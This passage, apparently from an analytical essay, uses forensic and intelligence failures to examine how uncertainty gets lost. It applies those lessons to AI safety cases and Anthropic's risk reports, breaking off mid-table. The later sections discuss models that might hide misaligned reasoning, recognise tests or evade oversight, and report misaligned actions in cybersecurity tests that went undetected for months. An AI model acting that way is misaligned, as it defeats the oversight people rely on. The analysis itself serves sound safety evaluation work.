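Sometimes nobody has a sound basis for an estimate, even to the nearest factor of ten. Kent knew that decision-makers rarely accept this. They would insist that they needed a figure for planning and threaten to get one from people who knew less. His office sometimes responded by supplying figures labelled "intelligence assumptions for planning". On one set of tables, about how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among its weapons, the staff printed a warning in red across the numbers in case someone separated the tables from the text. Interpretability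 specialists who cannot tell whether a probability is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 could likewise give executives a figure to plan with, labelled as an assumption that no finding supports.

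## Cases in which experts overstated their certainty

Official inquiries have traced how experts' uncertainty got lost in four cases: two in US forensic science, one in US and British intelligence, and one in British military aviation. People can lose sight of uncertainty when they make a measurement, weigh it, describe it, summarise it or act on it. The four cases went wrong at different steps, so they call for different precautions.

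### Hair comparison at the FBI

A jury convicted Kirk Odom of a 1981 rape and robbery after the victim identified him and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was consistent with his. DNA testing later showed that the hair was not his, and a judge overturned the conviction in 2012.

After three exonerations involving FBI hair testimony, the FBI and the Justice Department reviewed old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) gives the first results. Reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials where examiners had testified against the defendant. Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in court or in a laboratory report. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and states had executed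 nine of them.

*Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains why a hair examiner could truthfully say only that the suspect was one of an unknown number of possible sources. An examiner compares more than 20 characteristics of a hair from the crime scene with those of perhaps 50 hairs from the suspect. Hairs from the same head differ, and hairs from two people can look alike. Nobody knew how many people would match a given hair, so nobody could calculate a likelihood ratio.

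The reviewers counted three kinds of statement as errors:

1. The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
2. The examiner gave a probability, or called such a match rare, in a way that suggested valid statistics.
3. The examiner cited the number of hairs they had examined, and how seldom they had been unable to tell two people's hairs apart, as evidence that this hair belonged to a particular person.

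Examiners rarely learn the right answer in casework, so the third kind is not a record of accuracy, even though it sounds like one. An examiner who wrongly linked a hair to a defendant would probably have remembered the case as a success.

The 96% describes misleading testimony, not wrong matches. Some evidence on wrong matches comes from 2002, when FBI researchers used mitochondrial DNA to recheck hairs from earlier cases. In 9 of 80 comparisons (11%) where examiners had been unable to tell two hairs apart, the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people. Unlike a false-alarm rate, this share of positive results that were wrong depends partly on how often the police had found the right suspect.

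By 2018 the reviewers had covered more trials and many written reports:

| | Number reviewed | Number with erroneous statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trial transcripts | 484 | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports | 1,729 | 856 (50%) |

Cole and colleagues think pressure to win convictions is the most plausible reason for the difference. They also mention more ordinary explanations, such as testimony being longer and reports following templates. They do not know how many of the reports came from cases that went to trial, so the table cannot show how often an examiner wrote a careful report and then exaggerated the same finding in court. Still, the main failure was in the wording, because most examiners went beyond the cautious language available to them. Interpretability specialists who brief executives in person could also overstate their findings, and their meetings may leave no transcript to review.

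The FBI says its examiners no longer make such statements, and it now uses mitochondrial DNA testing as well as the microscope. Justice Department rules also forbid the department's forensic examiners from claiming 100% certainty. Checking whether examiners follow the new rules is harder. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the FBI Laboratory had not obtained transcripts for 78 of the 164 times its chemistry and trace-evidence examiners testified between 2011 and 2015. The laboratory blamed missing transcripts and unresponsive courts, but GAO obtained 36 of the 78.

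### The fingerprint of Brandon Mayfield

In March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared an image of it. The FBI searched a database of millions of prints and found 20 candidates. An examiner concluded that one of the candidates, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed. In May agents arrested Mayfield as a material witness, using an affidavit that described the match as a "100% identification". He spent two weeks in jail. A court released him after Spanish police identified an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print.

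The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) attributes the FBI's mistaken match partly to bad luck. As many as ten features of the Madrid print closely resembled features of Mayfield's. But searching a large database makes such a coincidence more likely. If one print in 10 million would agree this closely by chance, a search of 10 million prints that did not include the true source would find at least one such print about 63% of the time.

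The examiners then made measurement errors. They believed they had found at least 15 matching features, but only ten of these corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General concluded that they had looked at Mayfield's clear print and then thought they saw the other features in murky parts of the Madrid print. For seven of the ten, they could not reliably tell whether a ridge ended or split.

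The examiners also weighed the differences between the prints badly. Under FBI rules, one difference without a valid explanation was enough to exclude a suspect. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed it to a second touch, possibly by someone else. They had an explanation for every other difference. The Inspector General found each explanation plausible, but thought the examiners had needed too many. If a match depends on five independent explanations that are each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

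Researchers who read an NLA's text after seeing a model cheat could similarly mistake a vague phrase for a reference to the cheating. The Inspector General recommended that examiners write down the features of a crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. Researchers could likewise write down what they take the NLA's text to mean before they read the transcript.

The later checks added less assurance than they seemed to. The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He declined to be interviewed, and the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that this had biased him. The unit chief admitted that his respect for both colleagues had biased his review. In about three years as chief, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

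A court-appointed expert also agreed with the FBI. The Inspector General took this as a sign that workplace pressure was not the explanation, since the expert did not work at the FBI. But the court had asked him to review an identification the FBI had already made, so his agreement does not show that he would have made the same identification without knowing the FBI's answer.

On 13 April, the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reported a negative result. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed, the FBI Laboratory repeated that it was "absolutely confident". An early draft of the arrest affidavit described the negative report, but the FBI's representative in Madrid objected because Spanish sources had supplied it in confidence. The final version said only that the Spanish laboratory's preliminary findings were not consistent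 with the FBI's, and that its staff were believed to be satisfied after a meeting. The judge therefore read a weaker version of the best evidence against the match, alongside a claim of certainty.

### What experiments show about context and error

In a 2006 experiment, psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier. They told each examiner that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original judgement. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that context can change an expert's reading of the same prints.

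A larger study in 2011 used a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts, who knew about the investigation, had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect. Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the data inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original conclusion. Context may not explain the whole difference, because the 17 also disagreed with one another.

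In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples with known answers and record their conclusions, but don't study how the examiners reached them. The fingerprint test that Lund and Iyer used for their imaginary recipient, Alice, was a black-box study of 169 examiners, published in 2011. Besides making the six false identifications mentioned earlier, the examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, so they missed true matches far more often than they reported false ones.

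No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner working independently would have caught all six. This is good evidence for blind verification, a reform the Inspector General recommended after the Mayfield case. The study does not show how well the FBI's new procedures work in practice, because the participants were volunteers who knew they were being tested.

In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama estimated that the true rate of false fingerprint identifications could be as high as 1 in 306, based on this study, or 1 in 18, based on another from a Florida police department. Neither figure applies directly to one difficult print found by a database search, but both are incompatible with a general claim of 100% certainty.

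### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They made this judgment in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The WMD Commission (2005) concluded that nearly everything the agencies had judged about these weapons before the war was "dead wrong".

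Analysts discounted some of the uncertainty when they weighed the evidence. Most of what they knew about Iraq's weapons programmes dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. Since then Iraq had bought equipment with both civilian and military uses, and analysts tended to assume a military purpose. Intelligence officers were inclined to believe sources who reported active programmes and to dismiss those who denied them. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programmes, many analysts thought Iraq had fooled the inspectors.

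By this reasoning, analysts took even a lack of evidence of weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. The agencies also warned in the estimate that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's efforts. They were admitting uncertainty, but they allowed only for the possibility that the programmes were larger than they appeared. Analysts may learn very little from a failed search if the target is good at hiding, but the failure should not make them more confident that the target exists.

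Analysts also had fewer independent sources than it seemed. Most of the reporting on mobile biological laboratories came from one man, whom US intelligence officers had never been able to question directly. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000. If all ten repeat the same man's story, they multiply the odds by only about 3. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the president's daily briefings had made this problem worse, because repeated headlines made a few sources look like many corroborating reports. Silberman suggested that a steady stream of exaggerated information had misled the president, according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*.

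The estimate's wording removed more of the uncertainty by stating that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons, although the evidence showed only that Iraq could make them and might have kept some old stocks. Kerr (2004), in *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, notes that the document contained numerous caveats, yet the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers. One caveat, quoted in The Vindicator, was that the agencies lacked "specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD" programmes. A reader could not tell from this which of the estimate's firm statements it applied to.

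The agencies produced the estimate in less than three weeks, although such documents typically took three to six months. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official later said outsiders would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. But some people inside the government did disagree. The Air Force, for example, thought Iraq's small drones were more likely to have other missions than to deliver biological weapons.

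The agencies sounded even more certain in the unclassified summary they released that month. They cut "We judge that" from the statement that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes. They also left out the Air Force's dissent about the drones and an admission that they had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile. The Senate committee concluded that these cuts had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

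Britain published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in September 2002. The Butler Review, an official inquiry that reported in 2004, found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond. It called it a serious weakness that the dossier did not make the limitations of that intelligence clear. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, but did not explain that analysts thought this referred to battlefield weapons. The review said the claim should not have appeared without that explanation.

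The inquiries disagreed about the role of political leaders, or did not examine it. In 2004, the Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration in the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, thought that poor analysis could not fully explain why the assessments changed so sharply in 2002. It also accused officials of removing caveats and probabilities from their public statements. Silberman said that his commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

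Britain then created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, whose office now maintains the probability yardstick, and the US adopted the analytic standards described earlier. Nobody has shown that these reforms made judgements more accurate. They have only partly changed how judgements are worded, as the 2017 US report on Russian interference showed.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot-air duct.

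BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It should have revealed the danger from old design flaws. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

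Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE's analysts rated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable, although leaks were common in the fleet. They also left many hazards open or unclassified, and BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that it had dealt with them all. QinetiQ approved the work without properly checking it.

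The assumption made people look less hard, even before anyone wrote a summary. It also led them to give the flying record too much weight. Suppose a fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind. By the earlier rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1 in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the rate that the guidance for large passenger aircraft allows for a catastrophic failure. A developer who points to a year of use without a known disaster has the same problem, and a new model has less of a record than the Nimrod did.

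Haddon-Cave recommended shortening safety cases and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion. In 2010 the ministry set up a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Fatal accidents from hidden design flaws are so rare that counting them before and after 2010 would not show whether these changes worked. Inspectors could learn more by planting known errors in draft safety cases and recording how many the reviewers found.

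### Statements too vague to be wrong

Experts who have seen such failures may retreat into statements that nobody could prove false. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial in Wisconsin, a state expert testified that a hair from his shirt was "similar" to and "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another, and that she could say only "that it's not impossible" the two came from the same person. DNA evidence later cleared Avery of the rape.

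This testimony claimed almost nothing, but it may still have done harm. A juror could reasonably assume that the prosecution would not call an expert to say something uninformative. Such testimony was "appropriate" by the FBI review's standards. Cole and colleagues studied 125 exonerations involving hair evidence and found that appropriate testimony had contributed to more of the wrongful convictions than erroneous testimony had. State and local experts had stayed within the FBI's limits in 61% of their cases. These figures show that removing exaggerated statements would not have removed the problem. They do not establish that vague testimony persuades juries better, because it may have been more common and the juries also heard other evidence.

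A laboratory can also withhold useful information by being too cautious. In the Mayfield case, FBI examiners told the Inspector General that when they could neither match nor exclude a suspect, they usually declared the crime-scene print of "no value". Investigators then did not learn that the laboratory had been unable to rule the suspect out. The Inspector General recommended reporting such results as inconclusive. Investigators would then know that the question was still open, and examiners would be under less pressure to declare a match in a serious case.

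Intelligence analysts can be too cautious even when they give numerical probabilities. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The forecasts were good overall, and their main fault was underconfidence. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than the stated probabilities implied. Mandel and Barnes could measure this only because the analysts had given numbers.

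Nobody could run the same check on a system card that says only that "interpretability methods are imperfect", because that statement is true whatever a probe's error rates are.

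## Combining findings in a safety case and reaching a decision

When a probe detects nothing, researchers learn something about one model's activations on one set of prompts. An executive has to answer the much broader question of whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the steps from the probe result to that decision, so that reviewers can see where the reasoning might fail.

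### From a finding to a claim about safety

The author of a safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For the coding model, the top claim might be that releasing it does not pose an unacceptable risk of serious harm from deliberate errors. One subclaim might be that the model has no tendency to plant such errors, and the probe's silence is evidence for that. But the silence is good evidence only if three further claims are true:

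1. The probe works on this model as well as it did on the test models.
2. The researchers' prompts included the circumstances in which the model would plant errors.
3. The released version does not differ in this respect from the version the researchers tested.

Safety case authors sometimes leave out the steps that connect evidence to a claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published template that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument connecting the two, a sceptical reader has no particular step to challenge.

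Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of the argument. One defeater for the first claim above is that the new model may represent deliberate errors differently from the test models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers investigate each defeater. If they confirm it or can't settle it, the claim it applies to loses its support, and so does every claim above that one. A developer therefore can't keep a claim just because nobody has disproved it. Reviewers of the coding model could investigate the defeater about deliberate errors by running the probe on a deliberately faulty copy of the model.

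Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases because they want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare developers to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that the argument be attacked first by the team that wrote it, then by colleagues outside the team, and finally by external reviewers. In one example they cite, external reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch a missile inadvertently.

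### How doubts add up

Suppose the evidence from the probe not firing depends on three claims, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. If they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 85%, when no two can be false together, to 95%, when all three are always true or false together.

This 86% is the chance that the argument works, which is different from the chance that the model is sound. If the argument fails, the assessors are left with roughly the odds they started with, and the fault may still be rare. Three such claims, each with a 93% chance of being true, would give about the 20% chance of failure assumed earlier for the improved probe.

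Dependence matters much more when a developer offers two lines of evidence for the same claim. Suppose researchers also audit the model with an NLA and find nothing. For simplicity, assume the audit has the same error rates as the improved probe and the same 20% chance of not working on this model. Each null finding then has a likelihood ratio of 0.28, but multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the findings are independent given whether the claim is true.

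But the researchers tested both methods on the same model organisms, so both depend on the assumption that planted faults resemble natural ones. If that assumption is wrong, both methods may miss the fault.

| Why the two methods might fail | Combined ratio when neither finds anything |
|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 0.08 |
| A 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, plus an 11% chance that each method fails for its own reasons | 0.14 |
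| Only the shared assumption, with a 20% chance that it is false | 0.21 |

Each method has a 20% chance of failing in every row. If the last row is correct, a developer who multiplied the two ratios would overstate the evidence by a factor of 2.6. A third method that relied on the same assumption would hardly improve the 0.21.

A shared assumption can affect a whole safety case. METR notes that Anthropic's February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 included four general claims that counted against all eight pathways by which Anthropic thought the model might cause a catastrophe. The first was that a model trained under Anthropic's current practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. If that claim is false, the risk rises on all eight pathways.

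### Putting a number on the whole argument

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of them necessary. They used two methods, multiplying the confidence in each component or adding up the doubts. With either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in every component:

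0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

100% − (7 × 0.7%) ≈ 95%

They caution that this applies when the components are independent and all of them are required. A safety case with several different arguments for the same claim might do better.

It is hard to justify 99.3% confidence in a judgement such as what attackers will do with a model next year. To put probabilities on such judgements, the researchers used language models as the panel in a Delphi exercise, a procedure in which experts give estimates, receive feedback and revise them. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those on the public site Metaculus. The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was to hold up. The panel gave seven of them probabilities of 62–73%, including the possibility that overall test scores miss a model's real capabilities.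 It gave 19% to the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning.

The researchers expect that further work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of these doubts, but the probabilities assigned to them are still far from 0.7%. The panel's answers varied little over ten runs (standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points), so the procedure is repeatable, but runs of the same language model can repeat the same mistake. The procedure's record on forecasting questions also gives it only limited support, because those questions eventually had clear answers and many defeaters never will.

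Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are very difficult to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves a safety case, partly by showing developers which doubts to tackle first. They advise showing confidence visually where possible, because executives may have little technical background. For instance, an executive would learn more from a diagram that shows the three claims needed to rely on the probe's negative result, with the weakest marked, than from "86%".

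There are other reasons to distrust a single number for a whole argument. The total depends on how many steps the author divides the argument into. If people tend to give 95% to any step that looks solid, an argument with three steps scores 86% and one with 30 steps scores 21%, even if the longer version only spells out the same reasoning. Authors would then have an incentive to hide steps. The number also leaves out every doubt nobody thought of. An author who knows the required total can also raise a step from 98% to 99.3%, a difference that almost no one could check.

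A number can also be ambiguous. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, and a forecast might itself contain a probability. Someone who is "95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000" has given two numbers, but the overall risk also depends on how large the risk would be if the argument were wrong.

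Still, an executive who wants to compare a risk with a limit needs a probability. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, suggest putting the probability inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a claim that the chance of harm above a certain size is no more than a stated percentage. The developer then has to justify that percentage in the argument. For the coding model, the safety case would have to include the starting odds, the probe's error rates and the chance that the probe does not work on the new model, and reviewers could challenge each of these numbers.

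### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a real argument of this kind. Its misalignment section covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model called Model 2. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and, according to Axios, does not plan to release it. Keeping Model 2 inside the company does not remove most of the dangers in the section, because they concern Anthropic's own research and computer systems.

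The report defines a particular computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave. According to the report, understanding a computation this well might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist. Anthropic is therefore estimating the risk from something nobody can yet measure directly.

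The company divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks down the expected catastrophic harm from each:

Expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
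| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

Pervasive misalignment affects a wide range of inputs, so it should appear during training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for Anthropic to miss, and the company is less confident about it.

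The other three claims apply to the whole argument. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Claim 7 is that the company's list of eight pathways to catastrophe is good enough. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an "accounting identity". It is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can measure the factors, and Anthropic rates them in words. He also objects to the company's view that its arguments probably still support an overall rating of "very low". Anthropic rates one part of the risk as only "low" in Claim 8, and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. On Claim 7, he argues that dealing with eight listed dangers is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because the company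 designed its defences with those eight in mind.

### Relying on what nobody has seen

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic not having observed severe misalignment. To support Claim 3, for example, the company argues that it trained earlier models in similar ways and would probably have noticed if they were severely and pervasively misaligned, but it saw no such misalignment. The same reasoning applies when the coding probe detects nothing, and Claim 1 corresponds to the assumption that the probe works. If a model could hide its misalignment well, the likelihood ratio for not observing any would be close to 1, as in nostalgebraist's criticism of the Claude 4 system card.

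Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. This makes it risky to estimate the factors separately and then multiply them. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false:

| | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of severe misalignment | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Share of the harm not prevented | 10% | 80% | 17% |
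| The two multiplied | 0.1% | 8% | 0.89% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.32%, about a third of the correct 0.89%, because both factors are high in the same circumstances. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic does not know about it, the company's detection methods have already failed, so it probably has not prevented the harm either.

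The evidence for Claim 1 includes tests in which the models were bad at covert reasoning, meaning reasoning that their written text doesn't reveal. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests. He takes some reassurance from the NLA evidence. Interpretability findings can therefore strongly affect the conclusion even when they directly support only one claim. If the NLA often misses test awareness, as it did in the blackmail test, Claim 1 is weaker, and so are the claims that depend on it.

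Recent events also give some reason to doubt that Anthropic would have noticed. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar discusses the incidents in cybersecurity tests that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. By Anthropic's account, the first incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

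Anthropic later judged that its models' actions in these incidents were misaligned but "within a narrow scope", because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. This gives some support to Claim 2, on harm from known misalignment. During the three-month delay before detection, Anthropic could have truthfully said that it had not observed such an incident, although one had happened. One delay is not enough to estimate the detection rate, but it shows that the rate was well below 100%.

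Feakins and colleagues object more generally to calling a system safe because its developer found no problems at deployment. Aerospace engineers base their argument that an aircraft is safe on decisions they made throughout its design and development, not just on the fact that it did not crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this longer process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

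AI developers should include evidence from training in a safety case. Anthropic's report includes some of this evidence. The company had a model check its training environments for tasks that might reward seeking power. Such evidence will probably be weaker than evidence about aircraft design until researchers understand much better how training shapes a model, because aircraft engineers know what each part of an aircraft is for, while AI developers usually don't know this about the parts of a model.

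### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments and usually agreed with the conclusion more than with the reasoning. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited, but the possibility made METR slightly less confident that the risk was low.

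In its review of the February 2026 sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. The alignment assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, so METR thought other such behaviour might also have gone undetected. It recommended deeper study of test awareness and of misaligned reasoning that a model's written text obscures.

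METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The executives who approved the release could not have had that evidence. METR's agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the conclusion was right than that the argument was good enough when Anthropic made the decision.

METR was more critical of a different part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but a safety case has to establish its claim, so an executive applying that standard strictly would have treated the claim as unproven. METR (2026) expected Anthropic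 to revise the public version, so the review seems to have had some effect.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but did not, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the argument

A sound safety case is of limited use to an executive who does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a well-written safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can now produce documents that look coherent but that no one has thought through.

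They propose two additional documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the account of the system, its safety and the decision is adequate, and identifies the simplifications that are "true enough" for the purpose. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision and gives evidence that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also states what they do not understand and whether that matters.

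For the coding model, an assessor might ask the executive what the probe would do if it failed to work on the new model. An executive who answers that it would almost never flag anything has understood the main weakness of the evidence.

The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Working out what its managers needed to understand led them to change the system, the safety case and the decision. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them, so it is unclear how well the tests would distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer.

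### Comparing the risk with a threshold

To decide on a release, an executive must also weigh the harm of releasing a faulty model against the benefit of releasing a sound one. If p is the probability of a fault, B the benefit and H the harm, then:

Expected gain from release = (1 − p) × B − p × H

Deployment has a positive expected net benefit only if the odds of a fault, p / (1 − p), are below B / H, where p is the probability of a fault, B is the benefit if there is no fault, and H is the harm if there is one. If the harm would be 5,000 times the benefit, the odds must be below 1 to 5,000.

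The assessors of the coding model started from odds of 1 to 1,000. If they take the improved probe's error rates at face value, a negative result lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000, and the model passes. If they allow for a 20% chance that the probe does not work on the new model, the chance falls only to about 1 in 3,600, and the model fails.

Running the same probe again cannot change this second result, because even repeated silence would leave the risk just above 1 in 5,000. The assessors need a different kind of evidence:

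| Further evidence | Chance of a fault | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe fires on a deliberately faulty copy | 1 in 9,700 | Yes |
| The probe stays silent on that copy | 1 in 1,350 | No |
| An NLA audit also finds nothing, and the two methods fail for unrelated reasons | 1 in 12,700 | Yes |
| The same audit, with half of each method's failure risk from a shared assumption | 1 in 7,300 | Yes |
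| The same audit, with all of the failure risk shared | 1 in 4,800 | No |

The results are identical in the last three rows, but whether the model passes depends on how far the methods share their weaknesses. A developer could easily leave this overlap out of a safety case.

The executive can also use the formula to work out how much a test is worth. The probe has about a 72% chance of firing on the faulty copy. If it does, releasing the model has an expected gain of about 0.48B, where B is the benefit of release. The test is therefore worth up to about 0.35B (0.72 × 0.48B), so the executive should be willing to accept a fairly long delay to run it.

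A restricted release is another possibility. Suppose offering the model only to customers who review its code would halve the potential harm and keep 80% of the benefit. The harm would then be 3,125 times the benefit, and a model with a 1 in 3,600 chance of a fault would pass.

This calculation treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain loss with the same expected value. Many people would want a stricter threshold for irreversible harm. The calculation also assumes that someone can put B and H on the same scale, which is hard when the benefit is revenue or faster research and the harm is loss of life.

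### Who should set the starting odds and the threshold

Small changes in judgement would reverse this decision. The model would pass if the assessors gave the probe less than an 11% chance of not working, or if they started from odds of 1 to 1,500. Someone who wanted the model released could make either change without saying anything obviously unreasonable.

The assessors who set the starting odds should write them down before anyone runs the probe. A developer's track record can't justify very low odds by itself. Even if 20 earlier models had all been free of the fault, the 95% upper limit on its frequency would be 14%, far above 1 in 1,000. To defend 1 in 1,000, the assessors would need an argument about how such a fault could arise, and an outside reviewer should be able to propose a different figure.

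The threshold is a judgement about what risk is acceptable, and interpretability specialists have no special authority to make it. Executives have that authority, but the company receives much of the benefit of a release, while other people may suffer much of the harm. If executives counted only a tenth of the harm, their threshold would be 1 in 500, and the coding model would have passed before anyone ran the probe. This is a good reason to have regulators, or at least people without a stake in the release, set the threshold.

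In other industries, standards often specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues (2025) noted that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, observes that Anthropic can use its risk reports to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. The company will therefore not necessarily stop when it reports a risk above the acceptable level.

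Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it but seems harmless. He accepts that a company may sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but wants a much higher standard for doing so when a release depends on the change. If executives raised the coding model's threshold from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 3,000 after learning that the risk was 1 in 3,600, the calculation would no longer constrain their decision.

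## Ways of writing the statement a decision-maker reads

An executive who compares a model's risk with a threshold may have only a few sentences about the probe. Specialists can word the same result in several ways, and the wording affects what the executive can do with the result and which mistakes they are likely to make.

### One finding in five forms

In *What is Successful Communication of Scientific Findings?*, Martire expresses the same footwear finding as a categorical conclusion, a phrase of support, a match probability and a likelihood ratio. A developer could report the result in similar ways when the improved coding probe raises no alarm. That probe catches 90% of faulty models, raises false alarms on 1% of sound ones, and has a 20% chance of not working on the new model.

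| Form | Wording | What the writer must know |
|---|---|---|
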